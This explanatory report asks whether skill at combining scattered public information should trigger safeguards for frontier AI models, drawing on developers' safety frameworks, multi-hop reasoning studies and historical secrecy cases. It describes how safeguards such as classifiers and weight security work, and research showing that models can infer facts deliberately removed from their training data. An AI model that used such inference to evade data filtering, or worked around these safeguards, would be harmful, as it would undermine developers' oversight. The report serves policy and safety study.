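# Whether the ability to synthesise information should be a dangerous-capability threshold for AI models

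## What a dangerous-capability threshold is

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability, stated in advance, at which the developer of an AI model commits to adding safeguards. The developer tests new models to see whether they reach it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put its first policy with such thresholds into effect in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later adopted broadly similar policies. These companies watch for obviously alarming abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human direction.

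Information synthesis means combining information from several sources into a result that none of them states, as students do when they write a decent essay. Some of what a person would need to do great harm may be scattered across public documents, and a model that could find and combine the pieces might save that person years of study. Whether developers should set a threshold for this ability is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on how thresholds work.

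### From a harm to a safeguard

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of capability above which a model requires stricter safeguards. In the post introducing its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments of this kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps between exceeding a threshold and applying the safeguards.

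The process starts from a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and how. One of OpenAI's threat models concerns people outside any government who carry out attacks with known biological or chemical agents. The company applies its framework only to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also wants a plausible causal path from the model to the harm, a way to measure the ability, a harm that people could not already cause with older tools, and effects that are immediate or cannot be remedied.

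The threshold describes the ability that would make the threat real. For the attackers just mentioned, it is roughly the ability to give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in making a known weapon. Evaluators can't measure this directly from a model because it depends on what a person and the model could achieve together. They therefore build tests that approximate it and decide beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior OpenAI staff, weighs the scores with any other evidence. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for more research.

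If the model has crossed the threshold, its developer must apply safeguards. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes a plan from October 2024 that gives a fair idea of what these are. Under this plan, automated classifiers scan users' requests and the model's answers and intervene when they detect something dangerous. Slower monitoring checks for anything the classifiers missed, and staff respond quickly when somebody finds a way round the restrictions. Anthropic can adjust the restrictions for vetted partners. Separate measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief could use them to run the model without the developer's restrictions. Anthropic activated safeguards at this level in May 2025.

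OpenAI followed this sequence with its Astra model in 2026, taking precautions weeks before it confirmed that the model had reached a threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced it could not rule out that the forthcoming model had reached the highest level for cybersecurity in its framework. Before making a final determination, the company paused work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements, and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations examine the model before release. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further evaluations had shown that Astra met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so at that level.

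A threshold is also a policy choice that can be changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that outside experts may inform OpenAI's threat models but that only an internal group approves them. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and by July 8 it had published the next version of the whole policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its own framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The commitments also vary in force. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from a more ambitious map of capabilities and safeguards that it recommends to the whole industry. Adding information synthesis to such a policy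 would therefore be an ordinary amendment, though how much it bound anyone would depend on where in the policy it was placed.

Capability thresholds differ from the compute thresholds in some laws. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the amount of training computation as a proxy that regulators have used. Computation is much easier to measure than ability, but it does not show which abilities a model has.

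### Capability, risk and safeguard

People often confuse capabilities, risks and safeguards. If a car can reach 250 kilometres an hour, that top speed is a capability, which an engineer can measure on an empty track. The risk is how likely the car is to do harm and how bad that harm may be, which depends on who drives, on which roads, and on how many such cars there are. A speed limiter is a safeguard because it lowers the risk without making the engine less powerful. To measure the car's true top speed, an engineer would first switch the limiter off.

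Evaluators of AI models do much the same. To find out what a determined attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities using a version that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available. The company treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

Crossing a threshold therefore does not make a model too dangerous to release. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Under a threshold for information synthesis, developers would owe the public certain precautions once a model passed some level of skill, but they would not have to make the model worse at it. Those precautions would be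 hard to choose, because nearly every user relies on this ability.

### What counts as evidence

Evaluators combine several methods, and the quicker ones are less direct tests of whether a model has crossed a threshold. Automated question sets can be run on every new model, but they mostly test what a model can answer. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises a well-known example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for primarily measuring knowledge and not the competence to carry out a procedure. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model and judge how good it is. They can follow up a promising answer, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow, but the result depends on the judgement of a few people. Human uplift studies come closest to the wording of the thresholds. They compare people who have a model with people who have only baseline tools,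 such as a search engine, and the difference in how well they do is the uplift. These studies are slow, however. Anthropic supported an extensive one in a working biology laboratory and still calls the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the work was finished.

The methods do not always agree, and often they leave the answer open. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal obligations, similarly says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. Both companies have responded cautiously.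 OpenAI has treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not show that they were below it, even without direct evidence that they had reached it.

This lopsidedness would matter for any test of information synthesis. A poor score on combining sources might be good reason to be reassured about a model, but a high score would not show whether the skill carried over to dangerous subjects or whether a person could use the model's answer.

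### Why biological weapons dominate the subject

Most of the evidence on whether models help people do dangerous things concerns biology. OpenAI builds safeguards against both chemical and biological threats, but it tests biological capabilities first because, it says, the worst biological attacks could do more damage. It uses the results as indicators for chemical and biological risk as a whole. In the most extreme case it models, a new agent as lethal and transmissible as the worst known ones kills millions of people, and few defences are available.

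The case for a nuclear threshold is less clear, although OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than those of radiological weapons. Anyone trying to build a nuclear weapon faces physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material and specialised equipment. Basic information about weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to produce a working device is extensive and classified. OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

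That contrast matters for information synthesis because combining public documents should get a person less far when the missing pieces are secret and the materials are under guard. The worry about public information applies more to biology, where researchers can also run at least some of the experiments in the open. The drawback of concentrating on biology is that a finding there may not hold for an ability that people also use on software or on the details of someone's private life.

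### The question, and three ways of putting it

Current thresholds specify outcomes in particular domains. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, refers to thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Information synthesis, by contrast, is a general ability that may contribute to any of these outcomes and to many harmless ones.

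*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) drew this distinction four months before Anthropic's first policy took effect. Its table of nine dangerous capabilities that evaluators should look for includes cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition, but not information synthesis. The reason is fairly clear from the text. The researchers left out many "generically useful capabilities", such as browsing the internet and understanding text, though they acknowledged that these could still be relevant to the dangers they had in mind.

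Yet the same table includes long-horizon planning, the ability to make and adapt plans with many steps across many domains. Few abilities are more broadly useful, so generality alone evidently did not keep an ability off the list. Shevlane and colleagues also described their list as non-exhaustive and expected the most dangerous scenarios to involve a combination of capabilities. The list is therefore weak evidence against a threshold for information synthesis. A prominent group of researchers did not single the ability out in 2023, when models were far less capable.

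The proposal to single it out now could mean at least three things, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

The boldest option is a separate threshold for synthesis. Evaluators would measure how well a model combines sources in general, perhaps on harmless subjects, and a high enough score would trigger safeguards regardless of the model's results in biology or cybersecurity. A developer would have to justify this by showing that general skill at synthesis is a good predictor of severe harm. It would also have to find suitable safeguards, but the score would not identify a particular harm, so it is unclear what a classifier should look for.

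A more modest proposal would make information synthesis a component of existing thresholds. Those thresholds would not move from, for example, helping a novice make a known weapon, but the threat model would include combining scattered sources as one route to that outcome, and evaluators would test for it within that domain. The ability might also add duties for a model that had already crossed a domain threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework offers a precedent in its treatment of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction. That ability has no threshold of its own, but if a model has it and also reaches a high level in a tracked domain such as cybersecurity, the framework requires an additional report on the safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. The case for treating information synthesis as a component would depend on evidence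 that combining sources is a bottleneck in the domain concerned and that a model removes it.

The third possibility is an early warning, where a high score would trigger further tests but no safeguards. OpenAI's evaluations already work this way. Automated tests come first, and the Safety Advisory Group can follow them with "deep dives", which include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies. A mistake would do less harm, because a false alarm takes up evaluators' time but doesn't restrict users' access. An early warning also needs weaker evidence. It would be enough to show that skill at synthesis tends to rise before the dangerous abilities do. But a warning is useful only while some models fail to set it off. Anthropic's models now pass most of its quick biology tests, so those tests have largely lost that value, and the same could happen to a test of how well models combine sources.

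## What counts as information synthesis

Suppose someone wants to keep a lemon tree alive through the winter. A model could help in several ways, only some of which count as information synthesis. The table lists these kinds of help roughly in order of how much the model adds to what it finds.

| Ability | What the model does for the owner of the tree | Synthesis? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Finds a page that states the lowest temperature lemon trees survive | No |
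| Aggregation | Lists the figures from ten plant nurseries side by side | No |
| Reconciling | Works out that the figures differ because some nurseries mean a brief frost and others a whole night, and picks the one that applies | Yes |
| Inference | Combines that figure with weather records that never mention lemon trees, and concludes that the tree would survive outdoors in one town but not in another | Yes |
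| Adaptation | Uses the size of her greenhouse and the power of her heater to tell her on which nights to switch it on | Yes |
| Original design | Invents a new kind of cover for the tree | No |

Synthesis begins when a model reconciles the ten figures by explaining why they differ. Anyone can check each figure against the page it came from, but the explanation isn't on any page. If one of the nurseries had published it, a model that found it would only be retrieving. The same answer can therefore be retrieval or synthesis depending on what people have already published, which makes the ability awkward to test.

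The boundary between synthesis and original design is less clear. An inference follows from its sources, even if someone still has to check whether it is true, while a new cover contains an idea that the sources don't imply. But most inventions combine known parts, and reasonable people could disagree about when a combination counts as an invention. Excluding original design keeps the term focused on the worry about scattered public documents. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons already covers something closer to invention.

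Researchers draw similar but not identical distinctions. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) separates deep search, where the main difficulty is finding rare facts, from deep research, where it is reconciling sources and organising them into a consistent report. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied real questions put to chatbots and distinguished factoid questions, which a single verifiable source can answer, from analytical questions, which need reasoning beyond retrieval. About 60% of the questions from people seeking information were analytical. The share that needs synthesis is probably lower, because the analytical group includes requests for instructions and advice that one good web page might satisfy.

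### Undiscovered public knowledge

People were doing this kind of work long before language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, of the University of Chicago's library school, wrote about "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning conclusions that published documents jointly imply but nobody has drawn. In the pattern he described, one body of literature links A to B and another links B to C, but nobody has linked A to C, often because the people who study A don't read work on C.

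In Swanson's best-known case, A was dietary fish oil, B was a set of changes in the blood, such as lower viscosity, and C was Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten in the cold. He collected 25 articles supporting the claim that fish oil causes these changes, and another 34 on how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. No citations connected the two groups, so a reader who followed the references in one would not have reached the other. Together, the articles implied that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, which nobody had proposed before, as Swanson recalled in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989).

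Doctors at Albany Medical College then tested the idea in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (Digiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989), randomly assigning 32 patients to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. They concluded that the supplements may improve tolerance to cold and delay the tightening of the blood vessels. Swanson took this as support for his view that unconnected literatures could be sources of new knowledge.

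The trial was small, and Swanson had drawn only a hypothesis from the documents, which doctors and patients were needed to test. The doctors also had their own medical rationale, that the fatty acids in fish oil help blood vessels respond to a poor supply of blood, so they might well have run the trial without Swanson. The case is therefore good evidence that combining public documents can produce a promising new idea, but weaker evidence that doing so saved anyone time.

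Swanson also had to pick a chain worth following. Almost any two subjects have something in common, so most chains from A to C lead to nothing useful. A model that produced thousands of them would leave its user to find the good one.

### Recall, documents and training data

A model may answer a question that seems to need several sources without combining any information. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could work out the year and then the host, or it could guess correctly because it has often seen her name near "United States". To rule out such guesses, they removed questions where the person and the answer might have appeared together in the training data.

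A model can know every relevant fact and still fail to combine them. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as when the director of *Jaws* was born, which requires two facts. They first checked that each model could answer the single-fact questions, and they switched off its ability to reason in writing before answering. The three models they report on in most detail, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, combined two remembered facts correctly between 37% and 64% of the time, and four facts at most 12% of the time.

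The same models did much better when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues gave the people and things invented names, so the models couldn't rely on memory, and added irrelevant chains of facts as decoys. All three models answered every two-fact question correctly and at least 94% of the three-fact ones. Accuracy fell on longer chains, and the best of the three answered only 29% of the six-fact questions correctly.

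This suggests that a model connected to a search engine is a bigger concern than its memory alone would indicate, because searching adds the facts to its context. But people who use models for research normally let them reason in writing. These results show what a model can do without written reasoning, so they are a poor guide to what a complete system can do.

Experiments with newly taught facts support the same conclusion. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models recalled single facts with 97% accuracy but scored close to zero when they had to combine two. Training on combined facts helped only with people who had appeared in such combinations. Even the largest of these models was tiny by current standards. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*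 (2024) reports a milder version of the problem in larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. These models could not combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

Models don't automatically combine facts from a prompt either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to eight billion weights after general training on a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The question was about as easy as a two-step question can be. It gave three birth years and three pairs of people born in the same year, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The best models were right about half the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added irrelevant text. More capable models got perfect scores on two-fact questions in tests by Detkov and colleagues, so the ability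 probably comes with greater size, further training or both.

A model can also use its training data to infer facts that none of the documents state. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Connecting the Dots* because developers might try to keep a model ignorant of something dangerous by removing explicit statements of it from the training data. That won't be enough if the model can work out the missing fact from hints in the remaining documents.

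In one experiment, the researchers further trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on statements of distance and direction, each relating a well-known city to one of five hidden places identified only by code numbers. Paris, for example, was "City 50337". The training data included about 5,000 statements for each hidden place, all using known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. The researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

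They then asked the model what the hidden places were, without showing it the statements again or letting it reason in writing. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had worked out. When asked to choose a food typical of the place from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57%.

Four other tasks used coin flips and mathematical puzzles. In one, the model had to learn whether a coin came up heads 70% or 80% of the time, which takes at least 122 flips to establish with 90% confidence. The researchers trained 24 copies of GPT-3.5, each on one of the two coins. For 22 of the copies, they could tell from the answers which coin the copy had seen. The model did poorly, though better than chance, at identifying two unnamed functions that had been mixed together. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5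 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both models. They still thought models of the time were unlikely to show this ability where safety was at stake, since real cases would need much more complex inferences from much messier data.

GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, whereas the models in *ImplicitHop* did far better with facts in the prompt. But GPT-3.5 was a much weaker model, and its task, estimating a location from many noisy distances, is closer to fitting a curve than to following a chain of plain statements.

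Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) later offered a simple explanation for this result in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They repeated some of these tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and examined what the training had changed. In many cases, the training amounted to adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity, which pushed the model towards a concept it already had. On this account, the model learns to treat "City 50337" much like Paris, so it can answer questions about the city using what it had already learned about Paris.

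If that explanation is right, the model was recognising something familiar from scattered clues, which is much easier than assembling something unfamiliar. A dangerous fact that developers had thoroughly removed might be unfamiliar to the model. But the researchers offer the explanation as a rough hypothesis, and it does not cover every case they tried.

Training may even involve a crude form of reconciling sources. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work in which models absorbed more from sources that the rest of their training data supported than from sources it contradicted.

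### Measuring synthesis on harmless material

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, made an early attempt to measure how well AI systems combine scientific papers. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) introduced PaperQA2, a system that searches the research literature. PaperQA2 answered questions about the literature, wrote encyclopaedia-style articles, and looked for claims that contradict each other. The title uses "synthesis" more broadly than this report does. Answering a question may need only retrieval, and an encyclopaedia article may do little more than aggregate. Looking for contradictions is the closest of the three to synthesis as defined here, because a contradiction between two papers may not be stated in either.

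More recent tests look at deep-research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a report. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 144 research questions. To create the marking criteria, an automated process followed links between Wikipedia articles up to three steps from a starting topic. Each link became a criterion, which a report met if it covered the relationship between the two linked subjects, and there were 44,102 criteria in total. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score, 57.04%, ahead of Grok 4.5 with 50.98%.

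All of those relationships are already in Wikipedia, so an agent could get full marks without inferring anything. The scores also depend on the search tool. Qwen3.8 Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 36.53% with its own web search and 47.94% with a tool that searched only a copy of Wikipedia. The Wikipedia tool probably had an unfair advantage because the criteria came from Wikipedia, but a gap of 11 points is still a reason not to treat such a score as a property of the model alone.

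*LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing synthesis. Its 203 tasks are based on the kinds of things people want to know at work and at home. Experts shaped the tasks around particular abilities, including integrating evidence from several sources, dealing with conflicting sources, and admitting when evidence is missing. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of 12 agents, with 63.4%, but that score also covers following instructions and presenting the report properly. Some agents lost marks because they stopped to ask for clarification or used evidence from outside the period the task specified. The marking was also imperfect, as the AI model that marked the reports agreed with human experts on about 84% of the criteria in a trial.

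A model's skill at finding evidence can differ from its skill at analysing it. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) scores the two separately, and found that leading models were close together on evidence while GPT-5.6 Terra was clearly ahead on analysis. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 90.2 on the logical part of one benchmark and 55.5 on the factual part. An evaluator interested in synthesis would want to see this difference, which a single score for "research" would hide.

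The choice of benchmark also affects which system looks best. *Dr.Credit* lists OpenAI's deep-research product more than ten points ahead of Google's on the ResearchQA benchmark, but about two points behind on two others. These figures come from earlier papers and may not describe the current products. A developer setting a threshold at a particular score would still have to defend its choice of benchmark first.

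Tests of inference from raw data are more directly relevant. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can use material they have not seen before. On average, their success rate was about 6% lower when they had to infer the underlying laws from data or a simulated environment than when they had to apply rules stated in the material. The gap is smaller than one might expect if inference were a fundamentally different skill, but newer models have since replaced those tested.

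Agents can also fail at a much earlier stage, by not reading what they find. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked models about 225 facts that had changed after their training, such as which club a footballer plays for. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of three versions of that OpenAI model, opened no pages in 53.6% of the cases where it searched, relying instead on snippets, the short extracts that appear with search results. In one case it confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal five months after someone else had taken over, citing an old article on the company's website.

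The habit often does no harm, and Luna still got 93.5% of the plain questions right. When Walters and colleagues gave seven model set-ups the same search results, answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Harder questions might explain part of that difference, but another test suggests that reading the page also matters. One model accepted 14 out of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page, and none when the researchers put the page in its prompt. A smaller model accepted 16 out of 49 when it had to search, and still accepted 8 with the page in its prompt. In some failures of this kind, the correct answer grew stronger inside the model before the outdated one overtook it. If models sometimes cannot resolve a conflict between their memory and one clear source, there is some reason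 to doubt how well they reconcile several unclear ones.

### Hard cases

Writing a textbook takes a great deal of synthesis. The author reconciles sources, fills gaps and puts the subject in an order that no earlier document had. But a model that finds the right passage and repeats it is retrieving information, however dangerous the passage is. Once a synthesis is published, other people can look it up. Swanson's argument about fish oil took synthesis to produce, but anyone has been able to read it since 1986.

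A review article that only lists what forty studies found is aggregation, but one that explains why they disagree, or pools their data into an estimate that none of them contains, is synthesis. The same distinction applies to a literature review written by a model, and a reader can't tell which kind it is from its length or number of citations.

A ranked list of links is best treated as retrieval, even though the ranking draws on many pages and no page states it, because it shows the reader where to look but gives no information about the subject itself. Search engines now also put AI-written answers above the links, as Ceron and colleagues point out, and those answers may involve synthesis.

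An answer tailored to one person's equipment usually counts as synthesis. For example, a baker might have no mixer and an oven that won't go above 200 degrees. Nobody has published a recipe for her kitchen, so a model has to combine what it knows about bread with what she has told it. But doubling a recipe to make two loaves also produces a result that no source states, and nobody would call that a notable ability. The definition doesn't set a level of difficulty, so a threshold would also have to specify how hard the combination must be.

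## The argument that combining public information creates danger

How hard a combination has to be before it matters depends on why anyone would worry about it. The worry about scattered public documents rests on an argument with four premises:

1. A whole can be dangerous even when none of its parts is.
2. Combining the parts takes labour and judgement, which keeps some people from the whole.
3. AI models remove much of that labour.
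4. For some severe harms, this was the obstacle that mattered.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. The claim that harmless pieces of information can be dangerous in combination is easy to accept, but it is much harder to show that the difficulty of combining them is what has been stopping people from causing harm.

### Harmless parts and a dangerous whole

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a catalogue of the ways true information can do harm, gives the example of a burglar who does better if he knows both where a family keeps its money and when the family will be home. The burglar might well have learned the two facts from different people, neither of whom thought they were giving away anything important.

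Intelligence agencies call this idea the mosaic effect, or mosaic theory. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) considers it uncontroversial as a fact. He adds that people usually use it as an argument in disputes over whether a government may withhold, suppress or collect information.

The United States has written the idea into its secrecy rules. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for secrecy and that the individual items do not already reveal. That last requirement is very close to the definition of information synthesis. The Federation of American Scientists found the same wording in an earlier order, and reported that the head of the US Navy had told his classifiers to pay more attention to such compilations.

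The rule shows that officials believe combining information can create danger, but it is weak evidence that combining public documents does so. It covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and an unclassified memo may never have been made public.

Some specialists in secrecy think that classifying compilations is usually a mistake. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published as an article in 1992, argues that a mere collection of unclassified items should stay unclassified, since an adversary could make the same collection. It also argues that if releasing one item does no damage, releasing a thousand such items does none either, because a thousand times zero is zero.

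This assumes that damage adds up item by item, but the burglar's two facts suggest that it need not. The chapter's better argument is that if unclassified pieces of information combine to reveal a secret, at least one of them should have been classified. That is sensible advice for an office that controls its own files, but nobody can follow it for the scientific literature, which is already in libraries around the world. If published findings can be combined into something dangerous, the step of combining them is one of the few points where a safeguard is still possible.

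### The criticism that anything can be a piece of a mosaic

Mosaic reasoning has no obvious stopping point. David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, made this criticism in *Sum of Its Parts*, a 2005 WNYC Studios radio interview about his forthcoming *Yale Law Journal* article on the mosaic theory. He accepted that innocuous information can become more dangerous alongside other information, but said the argument "could be extended to apply to pretty much anything".

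Pozen's worst example was a case in which the government wanted to close a whole class of deportation hearings that had traditionally been open. It argued that an enemy might benefit from piecing together details from the hearings, and the court let it close all of them without examining what each might reveal. Pozen also pointed out that such a claim is nearly impossible to rebut, because nobody knows who the adversary is or how he might use the information. This makes the argument attractive to an agency with a weak case for secrecy. He knew of only one lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records, in which the government had lost after making a mosaic argument. In that case, a reporter wanted summary figures on the FBI's use of a search power, and the judge did his own analysis and found the supposed danger unconvincing. The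 government usually wins national security cases anyway, as Pozen acknowledged, so its record doesn't show that it won because of the mosaic argument. According to Just Security, the government has used the argument more often since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

In an older case, concern about a compilation led the US Army to classify its individual parts as well. *Classification of Compilations of Information* describes a newspaper reporter's request for the Army's resource ratings for all 168 of its major combat units. The Army's own regulation said that the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. A trial judge ordered their release, observing that different people could have asked for the units one at a time. The Army won on appeal in 1982, partly by arguing that the full set was more sensitive than the individual ratings. By then it had also changed the regulation to make the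 ratings for a single unit confidential.

The chapter also mentions a puzzle about 500 missile silos. If the location of one silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified, it is unclear whether the locations of 23, or of 499, should be classified. A developer setting a threshold for information synthesis would face a similar puzzle, since no particular number of combined facts marks the point where an answer becomes dangerous.

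Pozen's criticism is strongest against a separate threshold covering every subject. Saying only that a model's answers could become part of something harmful does not distinguish one answer from another. The criticism is weaker when a developer names the dangerous result, such as a workable plan for a particular kind of attack, and explains which step the combined information would supply.

To test whether a model can assemble the mosaic, evaluators can give it the public pieces and ask specialists to assess what it produces. The judges in these cases had no such test and had to imagine what an unknown adversary might do with the records. But if the result is alarming, the evaluators will have good reason not to publish the details, and outsiders will have to trust a summary, much as judges have often trusted the agencies.

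### What kept people from the whole

The argument holds only if combining public information is difficult for at least some of the people who might do harm. If anyone could do it in an afternoon, a model that did it in a minute would make little difference.

Bostrom argues that drawing attention to the most potent ways of doing harm can be dangerous even if they are all already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search for the one most likely to work. Pointing out the most potent options shortens that search. He calls this an attention hazard. He distinguishes it from a data hazard, where the danger lies in specific details such as a blueprint, and from an idea hazard, where a general idea is enough because a capable person can work out the rest. Information synthesis could produce any of these, depending on whether it yields a detailed plan, an insight or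 just a short list of promising options.

Bostrom says it would be a mistake to assume that discussing a public idea can do no further harm. His list of the ways information can hurt people supports the claim that selecting and combining public information can be hazardous. But it doesn't show how hazardous, because he explicitly left aside how common or serious those harms are.

Combining public information could be difficult because finding and reading everything takes time, or because it takes judgement to know what to look for and what to believe. *Classification of Compilations of Information* considers a rule under which officials would classify a compilation because it took a great deal of work, on the grounds that an enemy should have to spend his own resources. For scientific data, a rough measure of "a great deal" was 15 person-years, a figure officials used when they considered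 releasing information from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The chapter rejects such a rule for work that a clerk could do, but accepts that a compilation may deserve secrecy if it took an expert to choose the right items or assess how reliable they were.

It also tells officials to assume that anyone who receives a document is highly qualified and knows all the related unclassified material. Scattering information does very little to hinder such an adversary. The assumption makes sense for a rival state with its own laboratories, but AI developers also worry about novices, whom scattered information should hinder most. Two episodes from the history of nuclear weapons suggest how much scattering hindered different kinds of people.

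#### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked two physicists with recent doctorates to design a credible nuclear weapon without using secret information. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left the following year. The project's name came from a worry at the time that some unspecified "Nth country" would be the next to get the bomb.

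The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, describes how the experiment worked. The physicists could use open literature and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid any contact with classified information. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because a committee member's reaction might have revealed whether they were on the right track. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three, with the physicists working part-time for a total of about three person-years. They chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because they found it more interesting, and might otherwise have finished much sooner.

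It is unclear whether the design would have worked. *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment* (Wellerstein, 2012) examines the parts of the final report that the government had released. Two reviewers had repeated some of the calculations with the laboratory's own computer codes, got different answers, and suggested that the designers' confidence was unwarranted. Censors had removed most of the details. The best evidence that the design would have worked was one physicist's memory, decades later, of a senior weapons designer telling them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

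The National Security Archive has since published papers that are more favourable. A State Department notice from the time described the design as workable, and James Frank, the designer who had made the remark, told officials at a briefing that the experiment was a success. Neither document, as released, includes the technical grounds for these claims. They make it more likely that the design was roughly right, but they don't resolve the reviewers' objections.

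If the physicists' design was right, scattered information was a weak barrier for them, since three person-years is very little work for a government that wants a nuclear weapon. It may have been a stronger barrier for nearly everyone else. The three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and when someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, they also knew from the start that such a weapon was possible.

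The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of combining sources than its reputation suggests. The physicists had to do calculations and solve problems as well as read, and no second team was given the same literature already sorted and explained, so the experiment can't show how much of the three years was spent combining sources. The physicists also reported possible security leaks in the open literature, so some of the information may have been dangerous on its own.

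#### The Progressive case

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer who specialised in energy and nuclear weapons, finished an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had written it for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, and said that his information was already public. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article for accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was secret, and when the magazine refused to remove those parts, the government went to court. *The H-Bomb Case* recounts that the editor, Erwin Knoll, could hardly believe that a writer with so little background had discovered what officials were calling perhaps the country's most important secret.

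According to the ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the government claimed the right to censor even public information if the information threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". This argument closely resembles the present worry about AI models. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find what Morland had found, and that other countries either had the information or could get it.

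Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He concluded that some of the important concepts in the article were not public. Even where the information was public, he thought the magazine underrated the skill Morland needed to recognise and absorb what was relevant, and to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. Warren compared this with the work of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Very few *Life* readers could have made that calculation.

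The article could both contain new concepts and come from public sources, because a correct inference from public clues is new until somebody publishes it. But the ruling doesn't trace how Morland reached each of his conclusions, so it is good evidence that a persistent writer without a physicist's credentials could arrive at something the government considered secret, but weaker evidence that he needed only public documents.

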